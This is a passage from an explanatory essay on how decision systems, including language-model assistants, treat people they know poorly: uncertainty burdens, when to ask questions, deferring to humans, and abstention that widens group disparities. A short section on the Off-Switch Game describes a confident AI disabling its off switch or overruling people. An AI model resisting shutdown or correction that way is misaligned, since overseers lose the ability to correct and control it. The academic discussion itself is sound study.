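Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) developed a version of this correction that also measures the uncertainty in the result, in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*. In one real dataset, differences between groups were statistically significant under the usual measures but not after the correction. That does not prove the groups were equal, since real differences can go undetected in small samples.

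These checks would have missed the problem with small hospitals, because the model gave each of them an ordinary estimate. George and colleagues instead tested the predictions for poorly known hospitals as a group, using the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart attack patients (at most 23 in three years). In new data, they matched each of the 1,302 patients at these hospitals with five similar patients at the busiest fifth of hospitals. They then compared each model's predictions with the actual difference in deaths between the two groups. Some models came much closer than others.

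A care home could do the same with newcomers. Three scores give little information about Ines, but the average for 100 newcomers with three scores each has a standard error of only about 1.5 points. If that average is 40 when the system predicted 50, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the system should lower its estimates for newcomers, even though its estimate for any one of them is still very uncertain.

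## Can being poorly known be a disadvantage in itself?

A wide interval does not show that someone's welfare is low, but Rowe and Voorhoeve (2019) argue in *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty* that having uncertain prospects can itself be a disadvantage. They open with a decision the UK government faced in spring 2009, when a new strain of H1N1 influenza was spreading. Buying enough antiviral medication and vaccine for the whole population, along with other preparations, would cost £1.2 billion, about 1% of that year's health budget. In decisions like this, planners often have no sound basis for giving each outcome a precise probability.

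### Why low estimates might count for more

Rowe and Voorhoeve's pluralist egalitarianism aims to improve people's prospects and make those prospects more equal, and also to raise the welfare people end up with and make that welfare more equal. It therefore combines the ex ante and ex post approaches to fairness.

Voorhoeve (2021), in *Policy evaluation under severe uncertainty*, sets out the case for adding caution to this view. When the evidence does not support a precise probability, a rational planner does not have to invent one and can use a range instead. Each option then has a range of expected values, and the planner may give the lower values more weight than the higher ones. Voorhoeve considers this caution permissible but not compulsory.

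He also gives a reason specific to public decisions. In studies of people's own choices, many dislike unknown odds and many are indifferent to them, but few prefer them. A planner who does not know each person's attitude can therefore use mild caution as a reasonable compromise.

### A cure with unknown odds

In Voorhoeve's example, Ayan and Bashir have an illness that will leave each with a lifetime welfare of 30 if treatment fails and 80 if it works. An established treatment works half the time, so its expected value is 55. A new treatment has a chance of working somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. Its expected value is therefore between

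0.2 × 80 + 0.8 × 30 = 40 and 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 70.

Voorhoeve combines these numbers using the Hurwicz rule, applied to expected values instead of outcomes. With a weight of 0.6 on the lowest value, the new treatment is worth 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52. That is 3 less than the established treatment, and this difference is the burden of uncertainty on each patient.

When the range is centered on the known chance, the burden equals

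(2*w* − 1) × (half the width of the range) × (the welfare at stake)

where *w* is the weight on the lowest value. Here that is 0.2 × 0.3 × 50 = 3. If *w* is 0.5, there is no burden.

| Chance of a cure | Range of expected values | Value if *w* = 0.6 | Value if *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 50 to 60 | 54 | 50 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 40 to 70 | 52 | 40 |
| 0 to 1 | 30 to 80 | 50 | 30 |

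The burden comes from not knowing the odds. Ayan's outcome under the established treatment is completely uncertain, but the treatment carries no burden because its odds are known. Many poorly known people also carry no burden. If the care home has a well-founded prior for newcomers, it can give a precise probability for each level of welfare Ines might have, so she carries no burden however wide her interval is.

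Ben has no such disadvantage either if good evidence supports the 80% probability that he has usual tastes. If the system can only narrow this probability to between 0.6 and 0.9, his expected welfare under Standard is between 5.8 and 8.2. With *w* = 0.6, this range is worth 6.76, only 0.24 below its middle. Caution this mild does not favor Hedge, whereas pessimistic maximin does.

### Insurance, information and equal burdens

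Some people face more of this kind of uncertainty than others. Voorhoeve contrasts farmers on marginal land in the Sahel, whose livelihoods climate change could ruin, with office workers in temperate regions. He argues that a cautious egalitarian has strong reasons to help the people who face more uncertainty, either by insuring them against bad outcomes or by learning more about the odds.

Both remedies work in the cure example. A cautious planner would choose any guaranteed welfare above 52 for each patient over the new treatment, although the middle of the treatment's range is 55. A trial that narrowed the estimated chance of success from 0.2–0.8 to 0.4–0.6 would raise the treatment's value from 52 to 54 without moving the middle of the range.

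*The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion* (Jabarian, 2020) compares two policies that differ only in how uncertainty is distributed. Ann and Bea will each have a welfare of 80 if cured and 50 if they go blind. Under the first policy, Ann's treatment has completely unknown odds, while Bea's works half the time. Under the second, each gets a separate treatment with a chance of success between 0.25 and 0.75. With *w* = 0.6, the first policy is worth 62 to Ann and 65 to Bea, and the second is worth 63.5 to each.

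The total is 127 under both policies, but Rowe and Voorhoeve favor the second because it shares the burden equally. A system that estimates Bea's interests well and Ann's poorly may divide the burden unequally between them, as the first policy does. If Rowe and Voorhoeve are right, Ann then has a claim to help even if she does not end up worse off than Bea.

Caution also strengthens the case for helping people who turn out to be unlucky. When a policy with unknown odds will benefit some people and harm others, moving resources from the winners to the losers reduces both inequality and the amount each person has at stake. Voorhoeve concludes that a planner who cares about both should be willing to give up more for an equal, certain result than either concern alone would justify.

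### Whose uncertainty counts?

Neither Ayan nor his doctor knows whether the new treatment will work. Ben, however, knows what he wants, and only the system lacks that information. Voorhoeve defines prospects by the information available to the decision maker, so Ben's prospects count as uncertain. It is harder to see how that uncertainty burdens him, because he may already know how Standard would turn out for him. He faces uncertainty himself only if he cannot predict what the system will do.

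Being poorly known can harm Ben even if nobody is cautious about unknown odds. If his tastes were known, the best-estimate rule would give him 9 whether they were usual or unusual, but when everyone gets Standard, the Bens average only 7.4. The whole loss falls on the unusual Bens, who lose 8 each, while the usual Bens, who are just as poorly known, lose nothing because Standard suits them.

So there are at least three disadvantages to keep apart, and they call for different remedies.

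| Disadvantage | Example | Direct remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Low welfare | Ana's welfare is known to be 4 | Raise her welfare |
| Uncertain prospects | Ayan's chance of a cure is between 0.2 and 0.8 | Insure him, or test the cure |
| A worse chance of being served well | The system chooses Standard for an unusual Ben | Find out what he wants |

A person can have high welfare even when the system's guesses about their evenings are among its worst. Giving that person priority for extra staff hours would be a poor response, because the hours would not stop the system from choosing the wrong program.

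### The sure-thing principle

The main objection to caution about unknown odds is that it violates the sure-thing principle, an axiom of standard decision theory. The principle implies that if two options have the same result in some circumstance, that result should not affect the choice between them.

*The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) illustrates the conflict with a version of Daniel Ellsberg's thought experiment. An urn holds 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. The table gives the value of four bets on a single draw under the Hurwicz rule with *w* = 0.6.

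| The bet pays 10 if the ball is | Range of expected values | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Red | 0 to 6.67 | 2.67 |
| Black or yellow | 3.33 to 10 | 6.00 |
| Red or yellow | 6.67 | 6.67 |

A cautious person prefers a bet on black to a bet on red, but prefers a bet on "red or yellow" to a bet on "black or yellow", even though the only change is that both bets now also pay on yellow.

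Voorhoeve accepts that there is a conflict, but replies that the attractive principles of rational choice cannot all be satisfied together and that there is more than one reasonable way to give some of them up. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that anyone who accepts these choices as rational must also accept decisions that depend on irrelevant sunk costs, or an aversion to free information.

An aversion to information would be awkward for a view meant to favor learning about people, but it can arise with the same urn. Suppose a ticket pays 10 if the ball is yellow, and also lets its holder name red or black as a second winning color. A cautious holder names red, which makes the ticket worth 6.67. Now suppose she will find out whether the ball is yellow before she names a color. If it is not, and she updates every probability in her range, black is worth 6 and red is worth 2.67, so she will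 name black. She can foresee ending up with a bet on "black or yellow", which is worth only 6, so she would rather not find out whether the ball is yellow before choosing.

People behave this way in the laboratory. *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion* reports that information can have negative value when it prevents people from hedging against unknown odds, and that the value people place on information is correlated with their aversion to such odds.

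Another economist has replied to Al-Najjar and Weinstein that information is valuable even to a cautious person, and that she is protecting her ability to commit to a plan. If the ticket holder could commit to red, hearing about yellow would do no harm. Complete information would not hurt her either, because she could always name the right color. An answer that settles what Ben wants is therefore safe for a cautious system, but a partial answer may not be unless the system can keep to a plan it made beforehand.

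### Jabarian's two urns

Jabarian's main objection is that caution can lead a doctor to choose the worse treatment. He first wrote it for the philosophy blog PEA Soup's 2019 discussion of Rowe and Voorhoeve's article. In his example, Ann needs two doses, and her doctor can use a familiar medicine or a new one for each dose. Jabarian represents the familiar medicine as an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls, and the new one as an urn with 100 balls in unknown proportions. The doctor draws twice, putting the first ball back, and Ann recovers if the colors match.

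Two draws from the familiar urn match half the time. If a share *p* of the balls in the unknown urn is red, two draws from it match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and higher otherwise: 0.58 when *p* is 0.7, for example, and 0.82 when *p* is 0.9. Using the unknown urn twice is therefore never worse and usually better. Jabarian argues that, on Rowe and Voorhoeve's view, the doctor should avoid it anyway because exposure to unknown odds is morally bad.

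This objection succeeds against a doctor who subtracts something for every draw with unknown odds, but not against one who applies the Hurwicz rule to Ann's final chance of recovery, as Voorhoeve does with Ayan's cure. For two draws from the unknown urn, that chance is between 0.5 and 1, so the rule gives 0.7 when *w* = 0.6. The doctor prefers the unknown urn for every *w* below 1 and is indifferent when *w* is 1. Jabarian himself notes that the worst case for the unknown urn equals the best case for the familiar one.

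The problem returns if the doctor decides one draw at a time. Suppose the first ball comes from the unknown urn and is red. The chance that a second ball from that urn will also be red could be almost anything from 0 to 1. The cautious doctor values that prospect at 0.4 and the familiar urn at 0.5, so the doctor switches urns, and Ann's overall chance is 0.5 instead of 0.7. As with the yellow ball, the doctor can avoid this by committing to both draws at the start.

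### When caution leads to inequality

Caution about odds can also favor an unequal result. Suppose one treatment will cure both Ayan and Bashir or neither, and another will cure exactly one of them. Under either treatment, each patient's chance of a cure is between 0.2 and 0.8. If *w* is 0.6, each patient's prospects are then worth 52 under both treatments.

The first treatment will leave both people at 80 or both at 30, with unknown odds. The second will certainly leave one at 80 and the other at 30, an average of 55. Suppose the planner counts that inequality as a loss of 2 per person, which makes the second treatment worth 53. Because the odds for the first treatment are unknown, a cautious planner values it at 52 per person and chooses the second. A planner with *w* = 0.5 would value the first at 55 and choose it instead.

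Rowe and Voorhoeve allow either choice, depending on how much the planner dislikes inequality and unknown odds. One critic objects that their theory requires every planner to care about inequality but lets unknown odds count only for those who happen to be cautious. The critic concludes that a planner should set *w* to 0.5 when the two concerns conflict. With that value, any planner who dislikes inequality at all would choose the equal treatment in this example.

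The objection is persuasive here because the patients' odds are equally unknown under both treatments, so their dislike of unknown odds gives no reason to choose the unequal one. Only the planner's caution about the result for the pair favors it. The objection would be less persuasive if each patient's odds were less certain under the equal treatment, because ignoring the uncertainty would then mean ignoring something the patients themselves might care about.

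### Caution for someone who would take the risk

Some people would accept unknown odds. Suppose Ayan can have either the new treatment or a guaranteed welfare of 53. A planner with *w* = 0.6 chooses the guarantee, because the treatment is worth 52. But if Ayan would put a weight of only 0.4 on the lowest value, the treatment is worth 58 to him, and the planner's caution leaves him 5 worse off by his own reckoning. Jabarian sees no reasonable justification for imposing caution on a patient who is known to be willing to take the risk.

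Voorhoeve largely agrees. He holds that planners should follow people's own reasonable attitudes as far as possible, and he recommends mild caution for populations whose individual attitudes are unknown.

Philosophers have debated a similar question about risks with known probabilities. Thoma (2023), in *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, gives the example of a patient who can either lose 2 years of life for certain or take a 10% chance of losing 18. The gamble has the smaller expected loss, 1.8 years, but both choices seem reasonable. Someone choosing for the patient might be free to use any reasonable attitude to risk, or might have to use one particular attitude or defer to the patient's.

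According to Thoma, Buchak argues that we should defer to a patient's attitude to risk when we know it, and otherwise use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her reason is that no reasonable person could complain that someone had been too careful on their behalf. Thoma points out that Buchak does not explain why a complaint about too much caution should carry less weight than one about too little. Stefánsson has extended Buchak's principle to cases where the odds are unknown.

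In some cases, people do seem to have grounds to complain that a choice made for them was too cautious. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that we may sometimes choose a riskier option for another person, even if it does not have the highest expected value. This is easiest to justify when all the options are bad. For example, if a minimally decent life required a welfare of 60, Ayan would have no chance of one with the guaranteed 53, but some chance with the new treatment.

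Thoma thinks the duty to defer depends on what attitudes to risk are. If a patient values safety for its own sake, a doctor who gambles takes away something the patient cares about, even if the gamble succeeds. If the patient is cautious only as a way to get more years of life, a successful gamble gives the patient everything they wanted, and the case for deference is less clear.

In medicine, some writers favor deferring to patients. Philosophy and Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* describes Nicholas Makins's argument that doctors should consider patients' attitudes to risk as well as their preferences about outcomes. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Others* (Zhou, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about therapeutic uses of AI when patients' attitudes are known.

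A system that knows little about Ben's tastes will often know just as little about his attitude to risk. If it defers to people's risk attitudes when it knows them and is cautious otherwise, the people it knows well will get the risks they would choose for themselves, while the people it knows poorly will get caution whether or not they want it.

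## When should a system ask or defer instead of deciding?

If Ben can say whether his tastes are usual or unusual, the system no longer has to choose between risking Standard and settling for Hedge. But answering takes time and effort, so the system needs a way to tell whether a question is worth asking. It also needs a way to tell when Ben, or someone who knows him, should decide instead.

### The value of a question

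The value of a question is the improvement the system expects from choosing after hearing the answer, minus the loss from asking, *c*. If Ben answers reliably, the system can choose Standard when he is usual, for a total of 17, and Reverse when he is unusual, for a total of 16. The expected total before subtracting *c* is 0.8 × 17 + 0.2 × 16 = 16.8, compared with 15.4 for Standard without asking. If the aim is to maximize expected total welfare, the question is therefore worth asking when *c* is below 1.4.

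Pessimistic maximin favors asking even when the burden *c* is much larger. Without an answer, it picks Hedge, which guarantees a welfare of 3. With an answer, Ana gets at least 7 and Ben gets 9 − *c*, which is above 3 as long as *c* is below 6.

| Cost to Ben | Expected total | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| No question | 15.4 (Standard) | 3 (Hedge) |
| 0 | 16.8 | 7 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 7 |
| 5 | 11.8 | 4 |
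| 7 | 9.8 | 2 |

The gap between 1.4 and 6 has two main causes. First, the best-estimate rule weights the benefit of asking by its probability, while pessimistic maximin ignores that probability. The answer changes the choice only if Ben is unusual, which has a 20% chance. In that case it raises the total by 7, so the best-estimate rule values asking at 20% of 7, or 1.4. Second, the best-estimate rule compares asking with Standard, while pessimistic maximin compares it with Hedge, whose total is only 9. A burden of 5 is therefore harder to justify under the best-estimate rule. A system that would otherwise hedge can often do better for everyone by asking.

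Whether to ask also depends on who bears the burden *c* of asking. If Ben bears it, the first 2 units don't lower the guarantee, because he would otherwise end up 2 above Ana. If Ana bore it, for example by waiting, pessimistic maximin would ask only when *c* was below 4.

For total welfare, as long as Standard is the best guess, asking Ben is worth 7 times the probability that he is unusual, before subtracting the burden of asking. If 1% of people have unusual tastes, asking is worth 0.07, although Ben still loses 8 if he is unusual and the system guesses wrong. Under pessimistic maximin, asking is worth 6 until unusual tastes become improbable enough to drop out of the credible set, and then it is worth zero.

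*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a similar definition to test whether language models ask people for the right facts. Each test is an optimization problem in which one person knows facts that are missing from the records. A solver computes how much worse the plan could be if a fact stayed unknown, so annotators do not need to judge which questions were worth asking.

### Why a small minority goes unasked

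Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, study what happens when a language model serves many people and can ask each of them the same number of questions. Their model works as follows:

1. Each user has *n* yes-or-no preferences, such as which kinds of activities to include in a travel plan.
2. Users belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes. One group starts with "no" on everything and the other with "yes" on everything. Each preference then flips with some probability below one half, so individuals differ from their group.
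3. The system knows the groups' sizes and the flip probability, but not which group a user belongs to. It asks about *k* preferences and guesses the rest.
4. The user's utility is *n* − *k* − (the number of wrong guesses), so answering a question costs as much as getting one preference wrong.

A system that maximizes expected utility infers the user's likely group and fills in that group's tastes. With ten preferences and a 10% chance that a user differs from their group on each one, guessing the majority's tastes without asking gives majority users an average of 9 and minority users an average of 1. If the system asks one question and fills in the other nine preferences to match the answer, both groups average 7.38.

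The question therefore lowers each majority user's utility by 1.62 and raises each minority user's by 6.38, so expected utility rises only if the minority makes up more than about 20% of users. If no answers are flipped, one answer reveals the user's group for certain, and the threshold falls to 1/*n*, or 10% here. If the minority is smaller than that, a system that maximizes expected utility doesn't ask, and each minority user gets a utility of 0 instead of 9.

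Park and colleagues find that with a 90/10 split and only three or six preferences, the system should never ask, whatever the flip probability. With 30 preferences, asking two questions is sometimes worthwhile, mainly when its guess about the user's group is fairly strong but could still be wrong.

### Why the best number of questions rises and then falls

Park and colleagues then replace expected utility with the *u*^ρ/ρ family of welfare functions, applied ex post to each user's utility. They measure inequality aversion by γ = 1 − ρ. The welfare function is total welfare at γ = 0 and approaches maximin as γ becomes very large.

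Inequality aversion changes the system's guesses as well as the number of questions it asks. The system may mix the two groups' tastes instead of filling in one group's throughout, so that it doesn't guess everything wrong for anyone. This is the same idea as Hedge.

The next table shows the best number of questions for 25 preferences, equal groups and a 10% flip probability. The figure for γ = 0 follows from the formula for expected utility, and the others come from Park and colleagues.

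| Inequality aversion (γ) | Best number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 |
| 10 | 2 |
| Approaching maximin | 0 |

The number rises at first because extra answers protect people who give an untypical answer. In the version with ten preferences, a system that relies on one answer leaves about 3.9% of users with a utility of 0, because it puts them in the wrong group and then gets everything else wrong. Three answers reduce this to about 1.3%.

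The number falls again because no amount of asking can raise the lowest possible utility. If the system guesses all the remaining *n* − *k* preferences wrong, the user gets a utility of 0, whatever *k* is. Asking about everything also gives every user 0. A maximin planner can therefore only make a utility of 0 as rare as possible.

With no questions, a user scores 0 only if their preferences are the exact opposite of the system's guess. After *k* questions, 2^*k* combinations of preferences score 0, one for each set of answers. With ten preferences and equal groups, guessing five of each gives about 6 users in a million a score of 0, and each of the first five questions at least doubles that number. The planner therefore asks nothing, to keep that number as low as possible. Everyone then averages 5, compared with 7.38 after one question, which is a large loss for avoiding a rare result.

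If no preferences ever flipped, one question would give everyone *n* − 1, and a system using maximin would ask it. The result that information is useless at the extreme depends on some chance, however small, that a user matches none of the guesses.

### What the sushi data add

Park and colleagues also tested real preferences from a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They coded each person's top two as 1 and the other eight as 0. They used a decision tree to order the questions, and the system filled in the rest with the most likely values given the answers. Each question carried a penalty equal to 0.3 of a correct preference.

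Total welfare was highest with four questions. The answers became useful enough to raise welfare above its starting level only at the third question. The best number of questions was still four for mild inequality aversion, but rose to nine at γ = 5 and ten at γ = 10, and did not fall after that. Park and colleagues conclude that more questions are always better as γ approaches the maximin limit.

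When the system asks about everything, the data and the model give different results, mainly because of the penalty for asking. In the model, everyone ends up with 0, which is no better than the worst result of guessing. With the sushi data, everyone ends up with 10 − 10 × 0.3 = 7, and a bad guess may leave someone with less.

However, the conclusion also depends on how the experiment fills in the preferences it does not ask about. Every person has exactly two 1s, so a system that asked nothing and guessed 0 for all ten would make two mistakes per person and give everyone 8, more than the 7 from asking everything. No way of asking can guarantee more than 8, so a maximin planner who could choose the guesses as well as the questions would ask nothing, as in the model. The tenth question is also unnecessary, because the first nine answers determine the last one.

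The score counts correct preferences even when they would not help anyone choose a meal. For example, guessing that nobody has a favorite sushi would be useless for recommending one. The data support the claim that moderate inequality aversion justifies asking more questions, but they provide little evidence about maximin.

The theory and the experiment assume that a question burdens every user equally. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the burden varies with the person's circumstances and with the question.

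### Asking when confidence is low

Many systems use a simpler rule and ask whenever their confidence falls below a threshold. Designers can set the threshold by trial and error or with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's scores into sets with a guaranteed error rate. *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies the method to language models that plan a robot's actions. The robot keeps every action that scores above the threshold and asks a person if more than one remains.

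To get a 90% guarantee, a developer could take 99 past requests for which the right action is known, record the probability the model gave to that action in each case, and set the threshold at the tenth lowest of these probabilities. If new requests resemble the old ones, the set of actions at or above the threshold will contain the right one at least 90% of the time. With a threshold of 0.15, a system that put 80% on Ben having usual tastes and 20% on unusual ones would keep both possibilities and ask him. If it put 90% on usual tastes and 10% on unusual ones, it would not ask, because only the first would meet the threshold.

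The 90% guarantee is an average over all requests, so it would hold even if the set contained the right action 95% of the time for a well-known group that made 90% of the requests, and 45% of the time for everyone else. The developer can fix this by calibrating each group separately, but that takes data from each group. With fewer than nine past requests from a group, the method cannot exclude any action at the 90% level, so the robot would always ask.

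A confidence threshold also doesn't account for the stakes. If a system is split 50/50 between two films and the better one would add 0.2 to Ben's welfare, asking him gains 0.1 on average. If it is 98% sure that a meal is safe for him, but a mistake would lower his welfare by 50, asking gains 1 on average. If being asked a question lowers his welfare by 0.5, only the question about the meal is worth asking, but a system that asks whenever its confidence is below 90% would ask only about the film.

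Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had language models estimate the value of each possible question and ask the best one if its value exceeded the penalty for asking it. They tested this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one set of tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best confidence threshold was 0.9 when the penalty was low and 0.5 when it was high, so a developer would have had to retune the threshold each time the penalty changed.

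In the same tests, the method lost its advantage as the penalty for each question rose. At a penalty of 0.05 it scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative. At 0.10 it scored 1.38, compared with 2.28, and at 0.20 it scored −0.96, worse than the 0 it would have scored by asking nothing. The method needs good probabilities, and Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were less reliable for medical diagnosis than for guessing animals. A system that knows little about a person may estimate the value of a question as badly as it guesses the answer.

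Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, compared a similar method with an entropy threshold, which stops asking once the system's uncertainty about the user has fallen far enough. When the system had only one chance to answer ambiguous factual questions, the threshold gave nearly as many correct answers but asked more questions. On simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk, their method satisfied 56% of new users' preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask good questions satisfied about 44% and asked about five times as many questions. A system that always asked scored about 6 percentage points lower than their method. Reasoning models asked fewer questions when set to think for longer, so general reasoning ability did not solve the problem.

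### Acting first and accepting corrections

Sometimes the easiest way for a system to learn is to act and let the person object. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed simulated users to correct a wrong answer, their method asked fewer questions and needed less clarification overall than the other methods.

If Ana and Ben face the same decision on ten evenings and Ben's tastes don't change, a reliable answer at the start is worth 14 before costs. The system could instead give everyone Standard on the first evening and switch to Reverse if Ben complains. Only unusual Bens would complain, so the expected cost is 0.2 × (7 + *c*). Here 7 is the total welfare lost that evening, and *c* is the cost of complaining, assumed to equal the cost of answering. Waiting for complaints has a lower expected cost than asking everyone when *c* is above 1.75.

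Relying on corrections burdens only the unusual Bens, though. They have a bad evening and then have to complain. An unusual Ben who doesn't know he can complain, or is afraid to, gets 1 every time.

### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

The system can leave the decision to Ben instead of using his answer to make it. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) gives a simple argument for this. A robot can act, switch itself off, or let a human decide whether to switch it off. If the robot is unsure what the human wants and the human is reasonably good at judging, the robot expects to do better by leaving the choice to the human.

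Deferring to the person is valuable for the same reason that asking questions is. If an action would change the person's welfare by an unknown amount *x*, acting is worth the average of *x*, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the person allows the action only when it helps, deferring is worth the average of max(*x*, 0), which is never lower than either of those values.

For example, a new activity might change Ben's welfare by +4 with probability 0.8 or by −6 with probability 0.2. Imposing it has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2. Letting Ben accept or refuse it has an expected value of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, since he would refuse it if it would harm him.

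But people sometimes choose badly. If Ben makes the wrong choice with probability *e* in either case, deferring to him is worth 3.2 − 4.4*e*, which is better than imposing the activity as long as *e* is below about 27%. If the system were 95% sure that the activity would help, it would estimate that overruling Ben was better once *e* exceeded about 7%, and if it were certain, it would estimate that overruling him was better whenever he had any chance of being wrong.

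Later work proves this more generally. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) derives the robot's choice for any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that it depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that a robot never disables its off switch when the human is fully rational, but that when the human makes mistakes, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

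This argument favors deferring most to people whose interests are poorly estimated, provided the system doesn't understate its uncertainty about them. The credible sets described earlier cover only about a third of newcomers whose tastes are far from average. A system that relied on those sets would be overconfident about these newcomers and would overrule some of them when it should defer.

### When abstaining widens the gaps between groups

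Machine learning systems usually hand uncertain cases to a doctor, judge or other official, not to the person affected. Researchers call this selective classification. The model makes a prediction if its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstains. This usually raises average accuracy, but it can widen the accuracy gap between groups.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tested the approach on five image and text datasets in which models rely on misleading clues. In one, a model looks for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so the model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients who have the condition but no tube, who may still be untreated.

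Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. On a dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst group, but from 77% to 95% for the second-worst. On a dataset of celebrity photos, the worst group's accuracy fell because the model was more likely to be wrong about that group when it was more confident.

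Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which is the model's confidence when its prediction is correct and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. A threshold of 1 removes all cases with margins between −1 and 1. The table shows the effect on three groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy with no abstaining | Accuracy with a threshold of 1 | Share of cases predicted |
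|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

Accuracy improves for the two groups that start above 50%, with a larger gain for the better-served group. It gets worse for the group that starts below 50%, because most of the confident predictions about that group are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that accuracy moves in these directions for a broad class of symmetric distributions.

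The study also compared each model with a reference that made the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spread its abstentions evenly across groups. The models performed substantially worse than this reference on the worst-off group. First training the models to do well on their worst group largely solved the problem, but this requires group labels during training. The study did not measure what happened to people after the model abstained.

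*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that models tend to be most uncertain about under-represented groups, so a system that defers when uncertain more often leaves those groups with an unaided human decision. If that decision is slower or less accurate, deferring adds to their existing disadvantage. An unusual person can lose out if the system is confidently wrong and never hands over the case, or if it hands the case to someone who knows even less about them.

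### Learning when the human is better

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, argue that a model should consider how accurate the human is before it defers. Suppose a model is 70% accurate about newcomers to a care home and 85% accurate about long-term residents, while the staff are 60% and 95% accurate. A model that abstains below 80% confidence would defer to the staff on newcomers and decide for long-term residents itself, so the less accurate of the two would decide for each group. A model that learns to defer would decide for the newcomers and leave the long-term residents to the staff.

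The usual method penalizes the model by a fixed amount each time it abstains during training. Madras and colleagues instead penalize it by the human's error on that case. They show that the two methods are equivalent if the human is equally accurate on every case.

In one study, a model learned when to defer to a simulated decision maker, using records of criminal defendants and of patients. The decision maker was accurate, highly biased or inconsistent. The inconsistent one had 30% of its decisions about one group, such as younger defendants, reversed. The model learned to defer less often for that group and more often for the other. The combined system was more accurate than either the model or the decision maker alone, and the most accurate versions also had the highest accuracy for their worst-served group.

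These results come from simulated humans with unusually helpful information. For defendants, that information included whether the person had gone on to commit a violent offense, which settled some cases completely. The method also needs data on how well humans decide about each kind of person, and those data are likely to be scarce for people who rarely appear in the model's training data.

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) found that abstaining on uncertain cases improved predictions of people's income. But the rate at which the system wrongly predicted a low income still differed by up to 40 percentage points between groups, and the gap was widest between white men and Black women.

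*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reports that abstaining when confidence is low disproportionately affects small subgroups. Its method instead decides uncertain cases in a small subgroup consistently with the larger groups that contain it. This avoids leaving people without a decision, but it has the same weakness as shrinkage, since the small subgroup may differ from the larger ones. The paper also cites a proof by Schreuder and Chzhen that some fairness criteria cannot be met if a model has to decide every case, so abstaining can sometimes make a system fairer.

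*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) warns that institutions might use uncertainty as an excuse to defer on people they would rather not serve. For example, a bank can discourage unfamiliar applicants without rejecting them by sending them all to a slow manual review. To detect this, an auditor would need to know how long each group waits and what decisions its members eventually get, as well as the model's accuracy.

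### The cost of waiting

Whether a delay matters depends largely on what the system does in the meantime. Suppose Ben's answer takes one evening to arrive. If the home goes ahead with Standard that evening, the answer still raises expected welfare by 1.4 on each later evening. If the home cancels the activity while it waits, expected welfare falls by 15.4 that evening. Asking then raises total expected welfare only if the same decision applies for more than 12 evenings in all, even if the question itself has no other drawback.

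A provisional choice is therefore usually better than none, unless it could do irreversible harm. Under pessimistic maximin, the system would use Hedge while waiting, which protects Ben from a bad evening if he is unusual but lowers expected total welfare by 6.4. If the wait is short, this loses much less welfare than using Hedge permanently.

### The burden of repeated questions

People the system knows little about will often face the most questions, because their answers are the most informative. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, but the tenth consecutive question is probably more tiresome than the first. They warn that frequent questions can erode trust and that some questions require people to reveal sensitive information, such as medical symptoms. They recommend always letting users decline to answer. The system should not treat a refusal as evidence that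 the person has no preference or that the usual option suits them.

There is little evidence on how much being asked questions burdens users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested their method with language models acting as users, and they call tests with real people an important next step. Their method still worked when the simulated user was inattentive, but simulated users don't get tired or lose patience.

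A system can also ask too few questions if it evaluates them one at a time. If Ben's answers are right only 80% of the time, a single answer cannot raise total welfare, because even if he says he is unusual, there is a 50% chance that he is usual, and Standard remains the better choice. But if his errors are independent, two "unusual" answers raise the probability that he is unusual to 80%, which is enough to switch to Reverse. Asking again only when the first answer is "unusual" gains 0.61 and takes 1.32 questions on average, so it is worthwhile if each question lowers welfare by less than about 0.46. A system that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first one. Both of the 2026 methods look only one question ahead, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues acknowledge is shortsighted.

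### People who cannot answer

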